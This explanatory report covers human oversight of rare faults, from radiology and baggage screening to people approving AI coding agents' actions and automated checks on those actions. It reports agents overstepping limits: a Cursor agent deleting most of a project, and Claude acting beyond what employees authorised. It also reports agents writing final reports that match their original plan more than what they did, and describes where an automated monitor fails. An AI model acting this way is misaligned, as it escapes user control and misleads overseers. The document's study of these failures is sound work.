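Lijo states that the experiment is not direct evidence about people. People don't have the costs written into their instructions, and the experiment gave the false rate in a sentence, whereas the low-prevalence effect usually develops as people work through many items. More relevant evidence comes from radiologists. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) describes a study in which 33 radiologists read the same 47 chest X-rays with clinical histories that changed how many abnormalities they expected. As the title indicates, they reported too many when they expected more. Another study, summarised in Health Imaging's *Radiology*, found no evidence that such expectations affected experts' skill in interpreting images. The two results are compatible if expectations change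 radiologists' threshold but not their sensitivity.

A company that tells reviewers how reliable its AI is should therefore have good evidence for that figure from the same kind of work. Lijo estimates that a company would need to audit about 67 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%. That is the rate at which a full check stopped being worthwhile in the experiment.

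## Approving the actions of AI agents

People who approve an AI agent's actions look for rare faults, as baggage screeners do, but each request usually also interrupts their own work. In one test with 1,053 people, 86% approved a clearly dangerous command.

### From a proposed action to a prompt

The language model inside an agent can't run a command itself. It writes a request, and a surrounding program called a harness carries it out. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six coding agents that work roughly like this:

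1. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or changing a file.
2. The harness checks the action against its rules, which may allow it, block it or require a person's decision.
3. If a person has to decide, the screen shows an approval prompt and the agent waits.
4. The harness runs the action or reports the refusal, and the model proposes the next one.

A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. How often the agent asks for approval depends on its settings. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode reads files in the project without asking, but asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Other settings let it edit files or do nearly everything without asking.

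Approval prompts typically show the command to be run, not its effect. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense one-line script that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards. Only someone who could read the script would know that it changed a single word. A short command can be just as hard to assess, because a command to run the file setup.py doesn't show what the file contains.

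Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including some about weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Some reports involved both. The reports can't show how much harm prompts prevent, because people seldom publicly report a deletion they stopped in time.

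### What "don't ask again" decides

The Codex prompt also included an option to stop asking about the editing command the agent was about to run. A user who chose this option would approve much more than one changed word, because the agent could then use the same command on other files without asking, and any mistakes would go ahead without review.

Permission that a user gives an agent for one task can cause damage in another. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding agent Cursor who turned off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

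A standing rule also changes which prompts are left. Suppose an agent would produce 100 prompts, one of them dangerous, and a rule removes 80 of the harmless ones. The share of dangerous prompts then rises from 1% to 5%, which should make the dangerous one easier to catch. But if the rule covers the dangerous action, nobody sees it. A narrow rule, such as one that allows a code formatter, is likely to remove only harmless prompts. A rule that allows any Python program could also remove the dangerous one, because a Python program can do almost anything.

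Broad rules are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. 62% of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

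People may grant some of these permissions without much thought. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps approving a request may be tired of it, so software should not turn repeated approvals into a lasting preference. They also recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a file with one command could reasonably try another.

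### Why repeated prompts lose attention

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. It differs from the low-prevalence effect, which depends on how rare faults are, although a long run of harmless prompts can produce both. Computer users often dismissed dialogs before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues summarise research in which few people read or understood Android apps' permission screens, and people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when these resembled familiar boilerplate. In a 2012 study they cite, only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app.

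Warnings can still work. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported on more than 25 million warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's insecure-connection warnings. Insecure-connection warnings often appear on harmless sites, so people may have learned to distrust them, although the warnings' designs also differed.

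Some designers have tried to break the habit by forcing a slower response. In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested dialogs that temporarily blocked the risky option and drew attention to the most important information. In one experiment, they first got people used to a dialog with a field that contained nothing useful, then put critical information in that field. People whose dialogs slowed them down were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people with ordinary dialogs.

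This evidence supports directing attention during a pause more than it supports the pause itself. As with the minimum reading times discussed earlier, someone can wait through a plain delay without reading anything. Five-second delays on 100 prompts would also add more than eight minutes to a session, giving users another reason to turn prompts off. It would make more sense to delay only dangerous actions, but something has to recognise those actions first.

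### One dangerous command in each session

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how closely people read approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work in a test environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about approvals.

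Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a second AI model that reviews actions in place of the user when Claude Code is in auto mode. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people rejected 6 that the check had allowed. These totals imply that both the person and the check stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

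| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

People therefore caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. The commands that got past the check were evidently harder for people to catch too. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the check alone, so a person clicking through prompts this way adds very little to the check.

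Testers caught about 17% of dangerous prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Habituation would explain this drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the prompt's timing was random, the late group may have contained more people who had clicked quickly from the start.

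Even early in the session, before they had seen many prompts, 83% of testers approved a dangerous command. Rest breaks or shorter sessions could therefore help people catch only a small share of the dangerous commands they missed. The testers may have formed a habit of approving over years of other dialogs, or they may not have understood the commands.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so it is unclear how far they failed to recognise danger and how far they were inclined to approve regardless. If they rejected harmless prompts 3% of the time, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw the conventional prompt had a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 0.75. On this rough assumption, Anthropic's testers were worse than those participants at telling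 dangerous commands from safe ones and much more inclined to approve.

The 13.6% may not apply directly to programmers at work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that a test environment could not be harmed. Programmers might check a command more carefully if it could delete a month of their own work, or less carefully if they were rushing to finish that work. Anthropic sells the automated check as part of its paid plans and published the results in the article announcing that the check would become the default, so an independent repeat would be useful. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be due to chance.

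### Ninety-seven prompts in a hundred

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (see the first section), up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The same users are thus quite willing to say no, at least to a plan. A plan arrives at a natural stopping point and describes the work in ordinary language. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan than a single command. They may turn down a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach, whereas most single commands are routine steps in work they have already requested. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore reflects differences in both how much attention users pay and how often they have something to object to.

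Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI model graded how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects, but users chose their own setting. If people switch to manual approval for risky work, those sessions would contain more harm however well they reviewed it. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, not everyday use.

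### What the automated check misses

The automated check judges an action from the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

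Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a lower catch rate than the August study. The company collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of a separate set of 10,000 actions from employees' normal work.

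In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may ask an agent to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says it has found no fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The August commands were clearly dangerous, so they were probably a better test of a reviewer's attention than of its ability to judge consent.

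The March figure can't show whether people would do better on such cases, because the sample is biased in their favour. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes any actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic said in March that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, after finding that people missed most dangerous commands, it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is consistent with that finding if carefully reviewing one important change is very different from answering the sixtieth prompt in a row. That seems likely, but the study tested only the second kind of review.

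### Showing what the action would do

If people miss dangers because a prompt leaves out what matters, a fuller prompt should help. The first section compared two of the screens in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which had 80 participants. There were four in all, and each gave its 20 users at least as much information as the one before:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
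|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this broke the user's instruction, so people still had to judge that themselves.

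Unsafe approvals were 31 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the first, but each decision took about twice as long. Adding information accounted for 22.5 points of the reduction. Rearranging the same facts accounted for the other 8, but that effect is uncertain. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a plausible range from a reduction of nearly 20 points to an increase of nearly 4. People decided about five seconds faster with the rearranged version than with the log.

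Whether the fullest prompt is worth the extra time depends partly on how often actions are dangerous. If one in 1,000 were dangerous and the median times and catch rates in the table held, people using the short prompt would spend about 4.5 hours on 1,000 decisions and have a 45% chance of catching the dangerous one. That is ten hours of review per catch, compared with about 12 for the fullest prompt. Each additional catch from using the fullest prompt would take about 15 hours. That would be little time to spend preventing a leak of customers' data, but a lot to spend protecting a file that anyone could restore from a backup.

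The catch rates would probably be lower with so few unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger in that case. Reviewers can approve a prompt in a moment, even if reading it properly takes 33 seconds.

The fuller screen also fell short in the most complex cases. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the rearranged version. All the statements shown to participants were correct, but in practice a program would have to work out the combined effect, and the researchers' own monitor detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. A reassuring statement about one of the 13 it missed might be worse than a bare prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how many people would notice the error.

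The effects of an agent's actions are difficult to predict, so Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a protected version of the files and then showing the user what changed. Their system, YoloFS, holds back every change until the user accepts it. It asks for permission during the work only when the agent tries to reach sensitive files, because a secret cannot be taken back once the agent has read it. Most of the review therefore happens at the end of the job, when the user decides on a list of changed files instead of a series of commands. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed less input from users. The tests did not measure whether people catch more faults when they review a list of changed files.

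### Setting the rules beforehand

Another way to avoid repeated prompts is to have people decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

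One group approved or denied each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model referred to it, which included all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
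|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Asked when the AI model referred an action | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach by agents. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who decided on every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. They saw fewer prompts but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included. They felt no less in control than the others.

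The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the participants. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under the "ask" rules, participants reviewed 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had approved nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

Both actions in the private information category went beyond the task, so a rule of "never" would have stopped them without blocking any necessary work. But participants couldn't know that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". The assistant read bank transactions or private messages in 36 of 70 cases.

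People with rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The strictest people had blocked some categories outright, so they weren't asked about those actions. That can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of overreaching actions in the rules group went ahead even when automatic blocks are counted as refusals. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the system was already protecting them, but Yan's experiment did not test this.

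More than half of the rules group joined later, without random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The definition of overreach raises a more serious doubt. It included calling the airport to confirm a flight, which all 31 people in the rules group who saw that prompt approved. Some of them may have liked the idea. Yan therefore measured how often an assistant exceeded its instructions, which isn't always how often it did something its user would regret.

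Yan suggests software could preview the prompts an "ask" rule would produce, or learn narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would end the wait for approval, but it would make proceeding the default, and people tend to leave defaults in place.

### More confidence from a better display

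Many users let an agent finish and then check its work. The record of its steps can be long and repetitive, so *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* introduced a clearer display. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. A green tick marked each requirement that the agent had supposedly met.

In the final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company used both the old display and the new one. With each display, they made 48 judgements about whether an agent's answer was correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements.

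According to the published averages, those two judgements came from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the clearer display did not improve the catch rate. However, people who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one.

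Reviewers' confidence rose most when they were mistaken. People who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. The researchers had based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a tick even when that reasoning wrongly counted a requirement as met. Each average comes from only 11 wrong acceptances, but a reviewer who has just read a column of green ticks has less reason to look again than one who is unsure.

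Users who don't open the record depend on the agent's own report of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in 11. Some omission is reasonable, since users don't need to hear about every file the agent opened. But the reports covered no more in sessions that later needed human correction, so users can't treat a report that omits a lot as a warning sign. The further an agent had strayed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan instead of what it had done.

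## Disagreement between reviewers, and tests of their work

In everyday review work, nobody knows which items are faulty, so an employer can't count the faults a reviewer missed. It can instead have two people judge the same items and see where they differ, plant faults, or check a sample of past decisions. Any of these methods can make reviewers look better than they are.

### Agreement beyond chance

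Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree on nearly everything, even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960, allows for this by comparing two people's agreement with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that they always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce.

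In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for tests. The counts below, per 100,000 women, are calculated from rates that Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) report in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* for 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

| | Second reader recalls | Second reader does not recall |
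|---|---|---|
| **First reader recalls** | 3,123 | 1,964 |
| **First reader does not recall** | 1,610 | 93,303 |

The readers agreed on 96.43% of the women. The first reader recalled 5.09% and the second 4.73%. If both had picked women at random at these rates, they would have agreed on 90.66%, recalling 0.24% and clearing 90.42%. Their actual agreement exceeded chance by 5.77 percentage points out of a possible 9.34, which gives a kappa of 0.62. Despite the high overall agreement, the readers agreed to recall fewer than half of the 6,697 women whom at least one of them wanted to recall.

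Kappa also depends on how common faults are, which makes it a poor way to compare queues. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of faulty items and wrongly reject 5% of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If half the items are faulty, the reviewers agree on 79% of all items and kappa is 0.58. If only 1% are faulty, they agree on 90% but kappa drops to 0.10, although both reviewers are just as good at the job.

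### Agreeing with the same machine

High agreement may mean that both reviewers are right. It may also mean that both kept the same suggested answer, as when Schroeder and colleagues' workers agreed with each other far more once they saw GPT-4's labels. Or both may have been in a hurry and relied on the same obvious cue. Kappa can't distinguish these explanations because it corrects only for agreement expected by chance.

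Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured how strongly a machine's draft shapes the work of trained annotators. Five students with months of experience marked up the grammar of 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The experiment also used two parsers, programs that do the same job, called Turbo and RBG, which were about equally accurate. For each sentence, four tasks were randomly assigned among the students. One student annotated the sentence from scratch, another reviewed that annotation, a third corrected Turbo's output, and a fourth corrected RBG's.

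The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the draft. They also had to mark every word as approved or corrected, so they could not approve anything by skipping it.

This produced three sets of finished labels. The table shows how often each parser's original output matched them, counting a word as correct only if the parser linked it to the right word and named the relationship correctly.

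| Finished labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

Each parser scored best on the labels people made by correcting its own output. Turbo's apparent error rate fell from 17.7% to 10.8%, although its output was the same. Each parser also scored higher on labels corrected from the other's output than on labels people wrote themselves, presumably because the parsers shared some answers that reviewers left unchanged. Two annotators who both corrected Turbo's drafts would therefore agree partly because both had stayed close to those drafts.

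The fifth student then compared the versions wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from, and preferred the human-written label to the corrected one in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The figure was 74% to 85% where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but only 52% to 58% where both parsers had given the same answer. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest showing annotators a machine's answer only where several parsers agree and leaving the rest blank, though they did not test this.

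In earlier tagging experiments, Marcus and colleagues found the opposite, that correcting a machine's output improved quality. Part of the difference may be that in the experiment by Berzak and colleagues, two people had worked on each human-written label but only one on each corrected label, so mistakes in the human-written labels had an extra chance of being fixed. The extra person can't explain why each parser did best on labels made by correcting its own output.

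### Why reviewers disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. In another experiment, Berzak and colleagues had two students annotate each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, then had a different student review each version separately. The two versions differed on 11.7% of words before review and 9.7% after. Review therefore removed about a sixth of the disagreement, and most of what it removed was probably simple mistakes. The rest may come from mistakes that the reviewers also missed and from sentences that experts can reasonably analyse in more than one way.

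Unclear instructions can cause much larger differences. In the Duolingo project described earlier, where annotators judge what a text implies about its speaker, Gao and colleagues wrote fuller guidelines and had people label a sample of texts again. For the speaker's gender, kappa between the old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Gao and colleagues attribute this to differences in how annotators inferred gender. Other labels raised similar problems. A sentence about driving suggests an adult in some countries but not in those where teenagers may drive, and annotators had to decide whether "This is a vegetarian restaurant" makes the speaker a vegetarian. (The new guidelines say it doesn't.)

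The guidelines probably changed the whole collection less than these kappas suggest, because Gao and colleagues deliberately chose many texts where a model's label differed from the old one. But the kappas do show that a vague definition can cause low agreement, and retraining or dismissing annotators would then be the wrong response.

An employer can get some idea of why reviewers disagree by giving them the same items again a few weeks later, without showing them their earlier answers. Careless reviewers will often contradict themselves, while reviewers who understand the rule differently will mostly repeat their answers. Someone who always makes the same mistake will also be consistent, so the employer still has to find out whose reading of the rule is right.

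### What a second reader adds

A second reader helps only with faults that the first reader missed. Let m be the share of faults that each reader misses, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both people miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

m² + rm(1 − m)

If each reader misses 20% of faults, the result depends heavily on r:

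| Correlation between misses (r) | Faults that both readers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

A second reader removes four-fifths of the faults the first reader missed if their misses are unrelated, but only two-fifths if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Misses become correlated when some faults are hard for everyone to spot, or when both readers have the same training, the same quota or the same misleading summary on the screen.

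Data from a Dutch screening region give a rough idea of the correlation in practice. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists had read without seeing each other's decisions. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found 82 more. Another 162 were found before the next screening. If all 162 had been visible on the mammograms and both readers missed the same share of cancers, each reader would have missed 28% and both would have missed 19%, compared with 8% if their misses had been unrelated. The correlation, r, would then be about 0.5.

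The true figure is probably lower, because some of the 162 cancers were not visible on the mammogram or had not yet developed. In research summarised by Gommers, experts judged in retrospect that readers had missed 14% to 35% of such cancers. Counting only that share would put r between about 0.1 and 0.3. The two readers were also not completely independent. Both could see whether the person who took the images had found anything suspicious, and both knew that a colleague would read the same case, which may have made some readers less careful.

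The second reader also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer, more than six for each extra cancer found, compared with fewer than four per cancer found for the first reader. False alarms rose because this programme recalled any woman whom either reader wanted to see. Requiring both readers to object would reduce false alarms, but a fault would then get through if either reader missed it. In the example with m at 20%, 28% of faults would get through if r is 0.5, and 36% if r is 0. Many programmes avoid both problems by asking a third reader or a panel to settle disagreements.

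Pairing readers according to their past performance does not seem to help. Gommers used nearly 3.6 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway to compare six ways of pairing people with similar or opposite rates of cancer detection and recall. None did significantly better than random pairing. This may be because a second reader is most useful when the two tend to miss different cancers, and detection rates don't show which cancers a reader misses.

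### Seeing the first reader's decision

A reader who knows what a colleague decided has a reason to go along with it. Cooper and colleagues compared 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision with 736,701 whose second reader could. The kappas in the table are calculated from their published rates.

| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
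| Second reader also recalls when the first does | 61.4% | 67.0% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Women recalled in the end | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers caught | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Second readers who could see the first reader's decision agreed with it more often, but the programme caught no more cancers. They seem to have copied only decisions to recall, since when the first reader had cleared a woman, the second was equally likely to disagree whether or not the decision was visible. When they copied a recall, the case usually skipped the third reader or panel, who might have cleared the woman.

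Most screening centres either always hid the first decision or always showed it, so other differences between centres may explain part of the difference in results. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled slightly fewer women where the system hid their decisions from second readers (5.09% compared with 5.35%).

Hiding the first reader's decision from the second made a larger difference in a Dutch programme that alternated monthly between hiding and showing it. Across 87,487 mammograms, the programme caught 83% of cancers when the decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible, but hiding it also led to about 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women. The programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, whereas in England a third reader or panel could overrule a reader who wanted a recall.

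In breast cancer screening in north-east Scotland, second readers could choose whether to look at the first reader's decision. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) measured agreement (kappa) for 81 pairings of 11 readers and found an average of 0.58, with a range from 0.21 to 0.96. Second readers were more likely to agree when the first reader had more experience than they did, which suggests that some of them looked at the first decision and deferred to it.

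Pairs of readers who agreed more did not find significantly more or fewer cancers. Some pairs had read only about a hundred cases together, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Higher agreement clearly reduced the third reader's workload. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 would refer 36 fewer cases per 1,000 than one with a kappa of 0.4. An employer who rewards agreement may therefore save money on settling disputes without improving the decisions.

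### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Agreement between reviewers can't show how many faults both of them missed. An employer can measure misses directly by seeding the queue with known faults. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat and then reveals that it was fictional. Under European rules, screeners who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

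The method works only if the fictional threats look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 such images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some bombs seemed to float at an angle above neatly packed belongings or pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay in plain view on a small purse, where no attacker would put them. The problem affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

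Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the fictional threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught about 82% of the others. The raters had spent an hour learning what to look for, so screeners at work may notice fewer oddities. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the score probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. They still find it useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on it also tend to do well on a separate test of threat detection.

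Tests by outsiders can produce very different results. Fortune (2015) reports that undercover testers got weapons and fake explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. This 4% catch rate is not directly comparable with the 88%, because the testers were trying to beat the whole checkpoint, including metal detectors and body searches. A checkpoint can therefore let weapons through even if its screeners are good at finding guns in X-ray images. In one case, an officer searched a tester who had set off the metal detector but did not find the fake explosive taped to the tester's back.

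Test results can also depend on who runs the test. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported in 2016 that the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA's) own undercover tests had probably overstated how well its screeners performed. An independent contractor had repeated the testing and got different results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared thousands of tests run by airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff, and concluded that TSA could not ensure the quality of the airport-run results. The public version doesn't give the catch rates or the causes. Screeners might recognise local testers, or local managers might prefer easy tests that make their airport look good.

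Companies that review AI outputs could make the same mistake by planting faults that are easy to create. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people caught most of the misspelt or invented numbers but missed most violations of the accounting rules. A company that planted only misspelt numbers would overestimate how well its reviewers catch harder errors. Faults from real incidents are better, as long as reviewers have not seen them before.

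Seeds also reveal nothing about false alarms, so the employer should plant items that it knows to be sound as well.

### How many seeds are enough

A small number of seeds gives only a vague estimate of a reviewer's catch rate:

| Seeds caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75–84% |

With 30 seeded faults, an employer can't tell whether a reviewer misses one fault in ten or one in three. To reliably detect a difference between two reviewers with catch rates of 80% and 70%, the employer needs about 290 seeded faults for each.

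If one item in 50 is a seed, a moderator who reviews 1,500 items per shift will see 300 seeds in ten shifts. A programmer who approves 100 agent actions a day would need 150 working days to see as many. The employer could plant seeds more often, but reviewers might then catch a larger share of faults because faults are less rare. For slower work, combining the results of a whole team makes more sense. The employer can then tell whether a new screen helps, but not which person needs training.

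### Checking approved items again

Blind re-review avoids the problem of unrealistic seeds because it uses real items. A second reviewer judges a random sample of approved items without knowing the original decisions. The sample should also include some rejected items, because otherwise the second reviewer can work out that a colleague approved everything in it.

Hiding the original decision from reviewers matters even when they are trained. When students in Berzak et al.'s study reviewed a colleague's annotations, they left 94.8% of the labels unchanged. Two students who annotated separately from scratch agreed on only 88.3% of labels. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but it suggests that an ordinary audit, in which the auditor sees the original answer, will find too few mistakes.

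The main drawback of re-review is that it needs large samples when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are faulty, and a reviewer catches 80 of them and raises no false alarms. That leaves 20 faults among 9,920 approved items. A random sample of 300 approved items would contain no faults about 55% of the time, and the employer might wrongly conclude that the reviewer misses nothing.

The second reviewer will miss some faults too. If each reviewer misses a share m of the faults, the chance that the second catches a fault the first missed is (1 − m)(1 − r). With m at 20% and r at 0.5, that is 40%. Even if the second reviewer checked all 9,920 approved items, they would find only 8 of the 20 remaining faults. The employer would then know of 88 faults and calculate that the first reviewer had caught 80 of 88, or 91%, when the true figure is 80%.

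Re-review takes less work when the most doubtful items are checked first. Gao and colleagues had a senior expert audit some labels at random and look more closely at selected cases where a model disagreed with the annotator. The targeted checks can find more mistakes per hour, but random audits are still necessary because targeted checks can't provide an estimate of the overall error rate on their own and will miss any mistake that the model makes too.

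Employers can also re-review items that later turned out badly, such as an approved command that deleted a customer's files, but the re-reviewer then has the advantage of hindsight. In the research that Gommers summarises, experts who looked again at the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer found visible signs in between 17% and 58% of cases. This range suggests that people differ a lot in what they count as visible. Mixing items that turned out badly with ordinary ones, without telling the re-reviewer which is which, would make the judgement fairer to the original reviewer.

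### What handling times reveal

Handling times are easy to record for every item, and some patterns in them strongly suggest careless review. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on a 40-word answer and ten seconds on a 400-word one, they probably didn't read all of the longer answer, which would take about 100 seconds at an ordinary reading speed. Times that don't change with the length or difficulty of the item are therefore more informative than a low average.

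A long review time may include waiting or interruptions, and a short one can be justified if the reviewer noticed an obvious fault in the first line. Unusual times are therefore a good reason to send someone's decisions for blind re-review, but not to discipline that person.

Ordinary handling times also don't show how long an item needs, since some people rush and others take more time than necessary. Error-time curves, which researchers introduced in 2015 for small online tasks, measure this directly:

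1. Choose items with known answers.
2. Give people several time limits in random order, such as 0.2, 2 and 20 seconds, and stop accepting answers when the time runs out.
3. Plot the error rate at each limit and fit a smooth curve.
4. Read off the time at which errors fall to an acceptable level, such as 10%.

The researchers recommend using at least seven time limits and ten people, which cost them about $5 for a simple task. People with no time limit took an average of 10.9 seconds to find a spelling mistake in a sentence, but the curve of error rates against time limits reached 10% at 5.5 seconds. A quota based on the average would have allowed about twice as long as people needed to reach that error rate.

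The same method can compare interface designs. People labeling an image needed 3.6 seconds to bring their error rate down to 10% when they chose from eight labels, and 5.0 seconds when they chose from 16. Typing their own label took 4.2 seconds, which was faster than choosing from 16.

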